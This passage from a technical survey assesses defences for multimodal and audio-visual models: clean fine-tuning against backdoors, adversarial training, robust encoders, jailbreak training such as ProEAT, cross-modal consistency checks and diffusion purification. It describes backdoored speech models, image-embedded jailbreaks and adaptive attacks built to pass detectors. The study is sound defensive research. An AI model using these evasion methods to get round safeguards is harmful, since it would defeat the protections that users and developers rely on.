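Fine-tuning on clean data weakens some backdoors much more than others. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of backdoored model on ordinary speech, again with two of the actors as targets. On Whisper-medium, the attack's success rate fell from 55% and 66% to 2.3% or less, even without recordings of the target. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, one clean dataset lowered the average only from 46% to 32%. Recordings of the target with correct transcripts reduced success to zero in every case, because they directly contradict the rule the backdoored model learned, but a developer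 would have to know or guess who the target was. *BadVideo* (2025) reports an even more persistent backdoor in a model that generates video from text. The backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time after up to 100 passes through clean data a tenth the size of the original training set.

### Checking where a model came from

None of these experiments tested provenance checks, which are meant to keep out tampered models and data. A publisher can release a cryptographic fingerprint of a model file, and a developer can compare it with the fingerprint of the downloaded copy. Any change to the weights along the way would produce a mismatch. But the fingerprints will still match if an insider planted the backdoor before release, or if the publisher unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model also has to trace the new training data, since the company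 in Bartolini and colleagues' scenario started with a genuine copy of Whisper.

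## Adversarial training

Fine-tuning on clean clips can leave a backdoor in place because those clips never contain the trigger. Ordinary training has a similar gap, since a model that learns only from clean clips pays no penalty for failing on perturbed ones. Adversarial training fills the gap by attacking the model while it learns and teaching it the right answer for each perturbed clip. Mądry and colleagues set out the goal for images as a min-max problem, and *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* extends it to sound and video. With θ for the model's weights, the developer wants to

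minimise over θ the average of max L(F(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ; θ), y)

where the average runs over the training clips and the maximum over all perturbations within the two budgets. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section. The outer minimum asks for weights that do well even against the attacker's best choice.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution, usually with PGD. In one training step on a violin clip, a developer might freeze the weights and run ten steps of PGD on the sound and video together, then run the perturbed clip through the model and update the weights to lower the loss for the label "violin".

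The next batch needs new perturbations. Old ones can't simply be reused, because every update changes the model and therefore its gradients.

The linear violin classifier from the first section shows how adversarial training changes a model. It gave the recording a score of 0.1, and an attacker could move the score by 0.16, so the worst case was −0.06. Suppose half of its 16,000 weights respond to faint regularities that add only 0.01 to the score. Those weights still give the attacker half of the 0.16. If training pushes them to zero, the clean score drops to 0.09 and the attacker can move it by only 0.08, so the worst case is now 0.01 and the answer stays "violin". But the model now misclassifies some unattacked recordings that it used to get right, such as a violin recording that scored −0.005 on the remaining weights and +0.01 on the zeroed ones.

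### Cutting the cost of each step

Each of the ten attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. Each training step therefore takes eleven pairs of passes instead of one, so a training run that would ordinarily take one day takes eleven. For a 32-frame clip, a visual encoder that handles frames separately would process 352 frames per training step instead of 32.

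Zhang, Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by sharing perturbations. They split each clip into segments, sample some of the frames and sound in each segment, compute one perturbation from the sample and copy it to the rest of the segment. With four segments of eight frames and two sampled frames in each, ten attack steps process 80 frames and the weight update processes 32. The total is 112 frames, less than a third of the 352 processed when every attack step uses all 32 frames.

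However, the method makes several altered copies of each sampled frame, which strengthens the attack but cancels out the saving. In this example, four copies would bring the total back to 352. The paper does not state how many segments or copies it used. It reports that sampling more frames improves the defence but takes longer, with little benefit beyond a certain point. Its text gives no training times.

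Their second change is a curriculum, meant to stop the model from overfitting to one kind of attack. During training they randomly sample parts of the clip and switch off random neurons in the fusion layer. The sampling ratio, the switch-off ratio and the number of attack steps start low, rise together and then reset. This can also save time. If the number of attack steps rose evenly from one to ten, it would average 5.5, and a training step would take 6.5 passes on average instead of eleven.

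In a test on one model, fixing both ratios at 20% raised the rate of successful defence by 3.8 points over ordinary adversarial training. Raising the ratios gradually added another 0.8 or 1.4 points, depending on the schedule, so most of the benefit came from the randomness rather than the growing difficulty. The paper describes the ratio for frames sometimes as the share it samples and sometimes as the share it hides, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

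### What the framework achieved

The main comparison tested the new framework and four other defences on eight audio-visual classifiers trained on Kinetics-Sounds. The three defences that involved adversarial training, including the new framework, beat the other two by 10.9 points. The new framework came first, averaging 2.28 points ahead of an adversarially trained version of the method by Yang, Wei and colleagues. On MIT-MUSIC the lead was 2.2 points, or about three of the 137 test clips. The paper shows the success rates only in charts, and its text gives no clean accuracy for the defended models, so the defences' effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

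The comparison also gives the new framework an advantage. Every defence was tested against a single white-box attack, the paper's own combination of the temporal invariance and modality misalignment attacks, and the framework trains on those same two attacks. The standard adversarial training in the comparison used ten-step PGD. The framework's lead of about two points could easily come from training on the attacks used in the test. An attack that none of the defences had trained on would have been fairer, and would also have shown whether the curriculum prevents overfitting as intended.

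### Which modality to attack during training

In theory, training against joint attacks also covers single-modality attacks, because an audio-only attack is a joint attack with δᵥ = 0. In practice, the model has limited capacity and the search for perturbations is imperfect, so robustness to each type of attack depends on how training effort is divided among them.

In the earlier example of modality bias, the right class had a lead of 6, which an attacker could reduce at a rate of 12 through the sound and 3 through the picture. With a budget of 0.4 for each, the attacker can remove the whole lead (4.8 + 1.2 = 6). Training that halves the model's sensitivity to sound limits the reduction to 3.6, compared with 5.4 if it halves the sensitivity to the picture instead.

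Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, developed a method that accounts for differences in vulnerability between modalities. During training, it uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much an attack on each modality would raise the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, such an approximation multiplies the budget by the sum of the absolute values in that modality's gradient. The method then adds a penalty for the modalities it estimates to be most vulnerable. They report that training with attacks on one chosen modality, or on all of them equally, gives worse robustness, and that their method improved robustness by 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets.

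The 2025 preprint of *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* uses three datasets. CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY combine speech, video and words, and AVMNIST pairs handwritten digits with spoken ones. The preprint also describes an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable modalities, which did more damage even to adversarially trained models. The training method uses single-step attacks, which need two passes per training step instead of eleven.

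### Robust encoders in language models

Applying the min-max objective to a whole language model takes a lot of compute, and the result depends heavily on the encoder the model is built on. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several image encoders in the image model LLaVA. They trained LLaVA in the usual way with each encoder, and in some cases also trained the projector and the language model adversarially.

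The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, with 500 images from each. The CIDEr score measures how closely captions match those written by people. The white-box attack can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. It is rerun with higher numerical precision on images where the first rounds fail.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
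|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| FARE, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

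When a multimodal model used an ordinary CLIP encoder, adversarial training ruined its performance on clean inputs and gave no protection against attacks. The encoder stayed frozen, so the projector and the language model had to learn from features that the attack had already distorted. FARE trains the encoder itself but keeps its features close to CLIP's, so that developers can swap it into existing models. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become.

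The AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained on perturbed images and their captions at very large scale. AdvXL-G had the same kind of pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but did worse despite being larger. Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale multimodal pretraining matters most and that scale in images alone is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is thin, because the only image-only encoder they put into LLaVA, ViT-B/16, is much smaller and was trained on far less data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

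The results weaken the objection that adversarial training takes too much computation for language models. Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L raised the caption score under attack by about 40 points, and adversarial training of LLaVA added only 1.9. For questions, the gains were 25.9 and 4.3 points. Most of the protection therefore came from the encoder, which one group can train once and others can download before training the language model normally. Adversarial training of LLaVA used three attack steps, which took about four passes instead of one. A single step took half as much computation and scored 42.1 on captions and 27.3% on questions, and five steps did slightly worse than three.

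### The loss of clean accuracy

The averages in the table show that a good encoder limits the loss of clean accuracy. AdvXLCLIP-L loses about four CIDEr points on captions and less than three percentage points on questions. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, averages 100.0 on clean captions, almost the same as CLIP, and 44.2 under attack, slightly better than the smaller encoder when LLaVA was also adversarially trained.

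The loss in accuracy varied between benchmarks. On TextVQA, where the model must read text in an image, LLaVA scored 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. On OKVQA, which asks for general knowledge about a scene, AdvXL-G lost only 4.3 points. Letters consist of fine detail, and a model that learns to ignore small changes in pixels probably loses some of that detail, much as the linear classifier lost its faint weights. AdvXLCLIP-H lost almost nothing on TextVQA, so the loss is avoidable, at least with a large encoder and enough training data.

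Robust models are still far from safe. The best caption score under attack in the table is less than half of the clean score, and the same model answers three in ten questions correctly. A developer gives up a few points on clean inputs in return for partial protection against attacks that may be rare. This tradeoff makes more sense for a filter that uploaders are trying to fool than for a tool that captions a user's own videos.

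### Attacks that training did not include

A model might learn to resist only the attack it trained on. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with a budget of 4/255 and found that it kept its advantage at 2/255 and 8/255, and against attacks that used a different loss. All of these attacks make small, computed changes to pixels, so the test covers only attacks similar to the one used in training. A weak test can also make a defence look better than it is. FARE's caption score was 39.0 under a single 100-step attack but 13.0 under the stronger procedure used for the table.

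Jailbreaks that involve no perturbation are harder to stop with an adversarially trained encoder. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing LLaVA's encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP only reduced the success rate of an attack that writes the harmful request inside an image from 36% to 34%. An encoder that resists perturbations still passes legible text to the language model, as it should.

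Lu and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their method, ProEAT, first trains the projector to give similar features for a clean image and its perturbed version. It then trains the projector and the language model together on perturbed images paired with manipulated harmful requests, with a refusal as the correct answer. This stage also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The weight of each part of the objective rises with a running average of its loss. The next table gives the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak, and accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about images.

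| Before → after ProEAT (%) | Jailbreak success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 → 5.4 | 54.5 → 57.7 |
| Bunny-4B | 26.6 → 0.2 | 55.4 → 54.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4 → 6.8 | 65.0 → 61.5 |

Much of this improvement may come from learning to refuse, with or without perturbed images. A version of LLaVA with ordinary safety training on VLGuard blocked all image-based jailbreaks of both kinds, while ProEAT still let through 18% of those with the request written in the image. ProEAT did better against manipulated text, where the most successful attack worked 8% of the time, compared with 50% after VLGuard training. Learning to refuse also involves a trade-off. When ProEAT trained LLaVA on one fixed refusal sentence instead of varied ones, the model began refusing legitimate questions and its accuracy fell to 50.5%.

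The results for perturbation size are less reliable. Lu and colleagues recommend a budget of 8/255 because accuracy was 57.7% there, against 52.9% at 4/255 and 52.4% at 16/255. But another table in the paper gives the same attack results at 8/255 with an accuracy of 53%, which is about the same as at the other two budgets.

ProEAT was also tested against attackers who knew about the defence. Three attacks succeeded 68, 98 and 100 times out of 100 on the original LLaVA, but only 2, 8 and 8 times on the trained one. However, all three are existing methods, and ProEAT uses one of them to manipulate text during training. The paper does not explain how it adapted them to exploit the defence. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which appeared a month earlier, also trains on attacks against images and text, and reports protection from white-box attacks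 on either.

### From images to sound and video

All of these results for language models concern still images and text, and the "multimodal" pretraining in Malik and colleagues' study used images with captions. The evidence for sound and video comes from the classifiers in the two papers, one by Zhang, Liang and colleagues and the other by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues.

Some of the work on images could apply to video. VideoLLaMA 2 passes its frames through CLIP one at a time, so a developer could train a similar model on AdvXLCLIP instead. Perturbed frames would then be less likely to mislead the model, but the model would still miss scenes that fall between the sampled frames. The soundtrack would also remain as vulnerable as before, and *SoundBreak* misled VideoLLaMA 2 through the soundtrack alone.

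Protecting against audio attacks would require an adversarially trained audio encoder. If audio encoders behave like CLIP, adversarially training only the language model could worsen its performance on clean recordings without making it any safer under attack.

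## Checking one modality against another

A cross-modal check looks for the disagreement between modalities that a perturbation can cause, whereas adversarial training teaches a model to withstand the perturbation. If the picture shows a violin and the soundtrack sounds like a drill, an attacker may have altered one of them, and the model should rely less on that one. An undefended model adds up the evidence from both, so one corrupted input can outweigh the other.

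Such a check can have three aims. Detection means noticing that the violin and the drill don't belong together. Identification means working out whether the sound or the picture is wrong. Recovery means answering correctly without the corrupted input, which is possible only if the remaining input contains enough information.

### Why two modalities cannot settle a conflict

When a model labels the picture "violin" and the sound "drill", the input may be a violin clip with altered sound or a drill clip with an altered picture. A rule that uses only the two labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. With three modalities, a majority vote can settle the disagreement, provided that the attacker has corrupted only one input.

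When two modalities disagree, other information can help show which one to trust. An attacker with only a loudspeaker can't alter what a voice assistant's camera sees, so the sound is more suspect than the picture. A test within one modality can also help. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) describes an earlier detector that transcribes a whole recording and an excerpt from it, then compares the results. The transcripts match for clean speech but not for perturbed speech, so a mismatch would be a reason to trust the picture.

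If the audio and video conflict and the system has no tie-breaker, it can only decline to answer or alert a person. That prevents some wrong answers, but it also lets an attacker get a clip rejected by creating a conflict.

### The odd-one-out defence

Yang, Lin and colleagues designed a defence against attacks that corrupt one modality of a three-modality model. This two-part defence replaces the fusion step of a model that already works on clean data.

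An odd-one-out network receives the three feature vectors and outputs four probabilities that add up to 1. The values o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the probabilities that the attacker has corrupted the first, second or third modality, and o₄ is the probability that all three are clean. The other part consists of four small fusion networks. The network e₁ combines everything except the first modality, e₂ and e₃ leave out the second and third, and e₄ uses all three. The fused output is a weighted sum:

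z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

In the earlier example of a violin clip, two clean modalities favoured "violin" by a margin of 3 each and the attacked one had a margin of −7, so the total was −1 and the model was wrong. Suppose that the odd-one-out network assigns 0.90 to the attacked modality, 0.04 and 0.03 to the clean ones, and 0.03 to "all clean". If each fusion network adds the margins it receives, the result is

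0.90 × 6 + 0.04 × (−4) + 0.03 × (−4) + 0.03 × (−1) = 5.09

and the model answers "violin". The corrupted input still has some influence, though. An attacker who pushed its margin to −100 without changing the probabilities would bring the total down to −4.21. The fusion networks therefore also have to learn to limit the damage.

Each training step teaches both parts together:

1. The developer runs a clean clip through the encoders. The odd-one-out network learns to answer "all clean", and the fusion networks learn the correct label.
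2. The developer perturbs each modality in turn, using an attack on the whole defended model. The odd-one-out network learns to name the perturbed modality, and the fusion networks learn to give the correct label anyway.
3. The developer updates the two new parts and leaves the encoders frozen.

This is adversarial training restricted to the later part of the model. Malik and colleagues found that such training gave LLaVA no protection behind a frozen CLIP encoder. The results probably differ because LLaVA had only the attacked picture to rely on, while here two encoders still supply clean features. The new parts contain only 3.3% of the model's weights on KITTI, but on EPIC-Kitchens they have 57.9 million weights, compared with 30.8 million in the encoders. Generating the attacks still requires sending gradients back through the encoders to the input, so freezing the encoders saves less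 computation than the 3.3% might suggest.

### How much the defence recovers

The next table compares the defence with gated fusion, an earlier method that scales each modality's features before combining them. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained both on perturbed inputs. They also tested a version of their model with a random odd-one-out network. The last column repeats the results of models that never used the attacked input, which show roughly what the defence would achieve if it always identified that input correctly.

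| Task | Attacked input | Gated fusion | Random odd-one-out | Trained odd-one-out | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy (%) | Frames | 6.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 14.3 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 7.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, average precision for cars | Camera | 57.2 | 17.9 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth | 46.5 | 1.8 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
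| | Stereo depth | 41.6 | 1.1 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, two-way accuracy (%) | Sound | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 64.2 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 59.4 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The paper's headline gain on EPIC-Kitchens, 7.8 to 25.2 points over earlier defences, combines results for verbs, nouns and whole actions. For whole actions alone, the gain is 7.8 to 14.1 points.

On EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, the random version gives almost no protection, so the protection depends on finding the corrupted input. On CMU-MOSI, the random version does slightly better than the trained one when the audio is attacked, so most of the protection there seems to come from training the fusion networks on perturbed inputs.

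The odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked modality between 73.4% and 88.6% of the time on EPIC-Kitchens and at least 93.5% on KITTI, where guessing would score 25%. It did best where the inputs overlap most, which suggests that it compares them, but it could also be recognising perturbed features by their unusual values. Replacing one input with the same kind of input from another clean clip would help to separate these explanations, since the new features would be inconsistent with the other inputs but otherwise normal.

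The network would make a poor alarm on EPIC-Kitchens because it recognised only 66.8% of clean clips as clean. These mistakes do less harm when the network is part of a fusion step. Wrongly excluding one clean input lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points, so doing it for a third of the clips should lower accuracy by less than three points. The defended model actually scored 31.4% on clean data, slightly more than the undefended model's 30.2%.

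The attacks in the table are adaptive, since Yang, Lin and colleagues computed them with full knowledge of the defended model. In a second experiment, they computed perturbations against a classifier for one modality and transferred them. Action accuracy was between 24.5% and 27.1% with the odd-one-out defence and between 22.7% and 26.3% with gated fusion, so a test with only this weaker attack would have almost missed the difference between the two. Ten steps of PGD may still overstate the robustness of the odd-one-out defence, as a single 100-step attack did for the image encoder FARE.

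The defence also depends on the attacker corrupting only one of the three inputs, and Yang, Lin and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work. This limit matters on EPIC-Kitchens even if the attacker changes only the picture, because changing the picture would normally disturb the motion input too. The clean soundtrack might then be the input that disagrees with the other two.

### Features pushed apart and rebuilt

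Tian and Xu worked with only sound and images. Their defence changes how the model learns features, then cleans up each modality's features separately before fusion, without using a vote.

During training, Tian and Xu add the cosine similarity of the sound and picture features to the usual classification loss. Minimising the total pushes the two sets of features apart. They argue that each modality then forms tighter groups, with violin sounds close to other violin sounds and violin pictures to other violin pictures. An attacker would have to change a feature more to move it out of its group.

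The clean-up step uses a memory bank M for each modality, which holds features from clean training clips. Given a possibly corrupted feature vector f, the defence looks for coefficients α that

minimise ‖f − Mα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁

and replaces f with Mα. The first term keeps the rebuilt feature close to the original, while the second favours using only a few clips from the bank. This technique is called sparse coding.

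Suppose a bank holds two features, (1, 0) for a violin and (0, 1) for a drill, and λ is 0.1, the value Tian and Xu used. In this simple case, the solution reduces each number by 0.05 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. A slightly altered violin feature, (0.9, 0.04), becomes (0.85, 0), which removes the trace of drill. But if the attack has already moved the feature to (0.3, 0.9), the result is (0.25, 0.85), which resembles a drill even more closely. The bank can remove changes that don't resemble clean data, but it can't correct a feature that already resembles the wrong category. Tian and Xu also average the rebuilt and original features, which improved performance but leaves half of the perturbation's effect in place.

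The table shows accuracy when the attacker perturbs both modalities. The last row gives the accuracy of a comparison model trained to make the features more similar, without a memory bank.

| Accuracy under joint attack (%) | MIT-MUSIC, FGSM | MIT-MUSIC, MIM | Kinetics-Sounds, MIM | AVE, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.38 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Features pushed apart, with bank | 42.31 | 18.27 | 9.99 | 11.44 |
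| Features pulled together, no bank | 31.73 | 15.38 | 13.89 | 8.96 |

Under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, the full defence raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 44 out of 104. Training the model to push the features apart, without the bank, gave 38 correct answers. Using the bank without that training gave 21, so the training contributed most of the gain.

FGSM takes only one step, so this result alone can't show whether the defence would withstand a longer search. A defence can distort the loss near the clean clip so that a single step fails, even though more steps would find a successful perturbation within the same budget. The ten-step MIM results suggest that this explains part of the gain, because only 19 of the 104 answers were still correct. The paper also doesn't state whether the attack's gradients passed through the memory bank. If they didn't, an adaptive attacker might do better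 by including the sparse-coding step, which is differentiable.

The defence also doesn't restore accuracy to the level of a model that uses only the clean input. When FGSM perturbed only the sound on MIT-MUSIC, the defended model scored 73.08%, compared with 81.73% for a picture-only model. When FGSM perturbed only the picture, the defended model scored 53.85%, compared with 59.62% for a sound-only model.

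*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* compares defences under white-box attack, and this method was one of the two that did worse than adversarial training. The paper also lists the odd-one-out defence among its baselines, but doesn't name it among those it attacked in this comparison.

### Whether the two defences contradict each other

The odd-one-out defence relies on modalities agreeing, while Tian and Xu train the modalities' features to differ, and the modality misalignment attack also pushes them apart. These approaches need not conflict, because they involve different senses of "agreement".

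Cosine similarity measures whether two feature vectors point in the same direction. The odd-one-out network needs something weaker, which is that certain sound features usually occur with certain picture features. Suppose a model has four features and represents clips as follows:

| | Sound features | Picture features |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Drill | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

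Training of the kind Tian and Xu used tends to push the similarity between sound and picture towards zero for every pairing, whether or not they match. Both of their encoders end by replacing negative values with zero, so the similarity can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when no feature is active in both modalities. Even when the similarity is zero for every pairing, a small network could learn which sound goes with which picture, and so detect a drill sound paired with a violin picture.

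Yang, Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that features needn't be directly comparable. They gave the odd-one-out network each modality's predicted scores instead of its features. The scores are easy to compare because they refer to the same categories, but detection worsened on all three tasks. On EPIC-Kitchens, the detection rate for attacked motion fell from 88.6% to 41.3%. They suggest that the features contain useful context that the scores lack.

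The misalignment attack changes the features of one clip after training, whereas Tian and Xu change where the features of all clips normally lie. In the four-feature model, the similarity is already zero, so the attack's extra term has nothing left to reduce. In an ordinary model, the attack may create an unusual pairing that a trained network could detect. A developer could therefore, in principle, combine the two defences by training an odd-one-out network on separated features.

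It's less clear whether the separation itself explains Tian and Xu's results. Pulling the features together also helped against joint attacks, and on Kinetics-Sounds it did better under MIM than the full defence. Separation showed its clearest advantage on MIT-MUSIC, where it raised accuracy from 51.92% to 70.19% when FGSM perturbed only the sound. It added less than a percentage point when the attack was on the picture. A model that had come to rely more on the picture would produce the same pattern.

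### Checking speech against lips

Speech allows a more precise check than the sound of a violin does, because lip movements should match the sound from moment to moment. Ma, Petridis and Pantic checked for this match to detect attacks on speech recognisers that use both audio and lip movements.

The detector uses SyncNet, a separate network trained to judge whether speech and lips are in sync. For each window of five video frames, SyncNet measures the distance between the visual and audio features at many offsets, up to a second either way. In a clean clip, the distance is much smaller at one offset than at the rest. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest one. If the median is 10 and the smallest distance is 4, the score is 6. If a perturbation raises the smallest distance to 7 and the median stays at 10, the score drops to 3. The detector flags a clip when its score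 is below a threshold.

The researchers perturbed the sound and the video together. The table gives results on a set of single words from BBC programmes, where the recogniser's clean accuracy was 97.20%. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The iterative attack is similar to PGD.

| | Recogniser's accuracy (%) | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
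| FGSM, largest budget | 10.40 | 0.99 |
| FGSM, smallest budget | 38.27 | 0.83 |
| Iterative attack, largest budget | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Iterative attack, smallest budget | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The detector worked best against the least harmful attack. With the smallest perturbation budget, the iterative attack made the recogniser fail almost every time, yet it was harder to detect than FGSM because it changed the video less. The loudest perturbations, which peaked at about 11% of the recording's peak amplitude, were the easiest to detect.

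On whole sentences, attacks that had to make the recogniser output an exact phrase succeeded 2% to 77% of the time, and the detector's AUC was 0.83 to 0.90. When up to half of the words could be wrong, attacks succeeded 42% to 100% of the time, and the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.84. More demanding attacks seem to need larger changes, which are easier to detect.

These attacks targeted only the speech recogniser. SyncNet is a neural network too, and an attacker with its weights could try to keep its confidence score high. Ma, Petridis and Pantic did not test such an attack. Their detector also can't identify which stream is corrupted or recover the original words.

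### An attacker who keeps sound and picture consistent

An attacker who controls both modalities can turn the violin into a drill in the sound and the picture alike, leaving no conflict to detect. If D measures how inconsistent the two inputs look to the check, the attacker can search for perturbations that

maximise L − μD

where μ sets how much weight to give to passing the check. This is the misalignment attack with its aim reversed, since the attacker now wants the modalities to agree. The extra condition leaves fewer perturbations to choose from, so the attack may need a larger budget or succeed less often. How much less is something that only a test can show. AudioHijack's adaptive version gave up little of its success to evade detection more often, though that detector compared attention patterns rather than sound and picture.

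Deepfake makers already produce consistent forgeries by replacing what a person said and generating mouth movements to match. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that this weakens checks like SyncNet, because the forging tools explicitly optimise lip synchrony. Their detector compares detailed features of the sound and the mouth at every frame, using both their product and their difference.

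The detector averaged 95.8% accuracy over real videos, videos with replaced speech, and videos in which the tool Wav2Lip had also regenerated the mouth. Comparing the modalities frame by frame was essential, since a version that summarised each one over the whole clip before comparing them caught only about 6% of the videos with replaced speech and unchanged lips. But the full detector caught only 82.8% of forgeries made with Video-Retalking, a tool it had not been trained on. Neither tool was designed to fool this detector, and replacing speech is different from adding a small perturbation. The results show that a forgery can pass a coarse check and still fail a finer one, but not that the finer check would withstand an adaptive attack.

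Consistent attacks are also a problem for language models. In Chen and Ghadiyaram's experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni usually gave the attacker's answer to visual questions when misleading speech and on-screen text agreed. A majority vote could make such attacks more effective, because it might discard the filmed scene as the one source that disagreed with the other two.

The speaker check and the reply check discussed earlier look for other kinds of inconsistency, but a developer could also ask the model itself whether the sound and picture match. The model would judge this using the same encoders that the attacker has targeted, so one perturbation might corrupt both the answer and the check. A separate checking network would at least force the attacker to fool two systems.

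### Ordinary clips that do not match

Many harmless videos have sound that doesn't match the picture. A narrator may speak over footage of whales, a phone may ring off screen, or a holiday video may be set to a pop song. Tian and Xu note that the sound and picture in some Kinetics-Sounds clips may not be completely related, even though researchers chose that dataset for audio-visual work.

Dubbing is especially difficult because it produces the same mismatch between face and voice as a forgery. In one test by Zong and colleagues, the fake videos paired one person's face with another person's speech, as a dubbed film does. Their detector flagged 95.6% of these videos, so it would probably flag most dubbed dialogue too. It wrongly flagged only three of 320 real videos, but the real videos were ordinary recordings of people speaking in their own voices.

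Suppose a platform receives 10,000 videos, of which 2,000 are dubbed, narrated or set to music and ten contain an attack that causes a mismatch. A check that flags 95% of all mismatches would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. Allowing for harmless mismatches would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could then easily disguise a perturbed soundtrack as background music.

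Checking the voice against the lips works better in a video call or a bank's identity check, because one visible person should be speaking and the service can ask for another attempt if the two don't match. But an attacker who feeds a prepared file into the call controls both the audio and the video.

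## Purifying the input and proving a limit

Purification processes an input to remove a perturbation before it reaches the model, using anything from a simple filter to a large generative model. Unlike a cross-modal check, it doesn't need the sound and the picture to disagree. However, an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can design a perturbation to survive it. A certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows about the defence.

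### Filters, resampling and compression

A moving-average filter replaces each audio sample with the average of that sample and its neighbours. If a perturbation changes three neighbouring samples by +0.001, −0.001 and +0.001, a three-sample average reduces the change in the middle sample to about +0.0003. Resampling and low-pass filters also remove rapid changes, and lossy compression can have a similar effect.

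Such methods can stop an attacker who doesn't expect them, as resampling stopped the "Hey Qwen" noises that Sadasivan and colleagues computed. But an attacker who knows about the moving average can raise all three samples by 0.001, and the filter then removes nothing. Such a perturbation is easy to find because backpropagation passes through the filter as it would through another layer of the network.

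In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested five filters in this way on a network that recognises spoken digits. After 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002, accuracy was 1% with every filter, the same as with no defence. Under FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that only queries the system, accuracy was 16% to 24% with a filter and 21% without one.

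### Cleaning sound with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data in small steps. Developers usually start it from pure noise to generate something new. AudioPure, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, uses only the last few steps:

1. It adds random noise to the waveform, enough to drown the perturbation.
2. It runs the diffusion model for the same number of steps to remove the noise, and ideally the perturbation too.
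3. It passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

After n steps of adding noise, the waveform x has become

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₙ is the share of the original signal's power that remains. Suppose the first three steps add noise with variances of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. Then ᾱ₃ is about 0.9994, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024, twelve times a budget of 0.002.

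The table compares AudioPure, using three steps, with other defences. The attackers knew about each defence and computed gradients through it.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with an ℓ2 budget, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
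| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Same method on spectrograms | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 | – |

AudioPure did better than adversarial training against PGD, but worse against FAKEBOB. The version that cleans spectrograms looked best after ten attack steps but fell well behind after 100, so a short test would have made the weaker purifier look better.

The amount of noise involves a trade-off. The next table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD and the time a graphics processor takes to process a clip of about one second.

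| Accuracy (%) by attack budget | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
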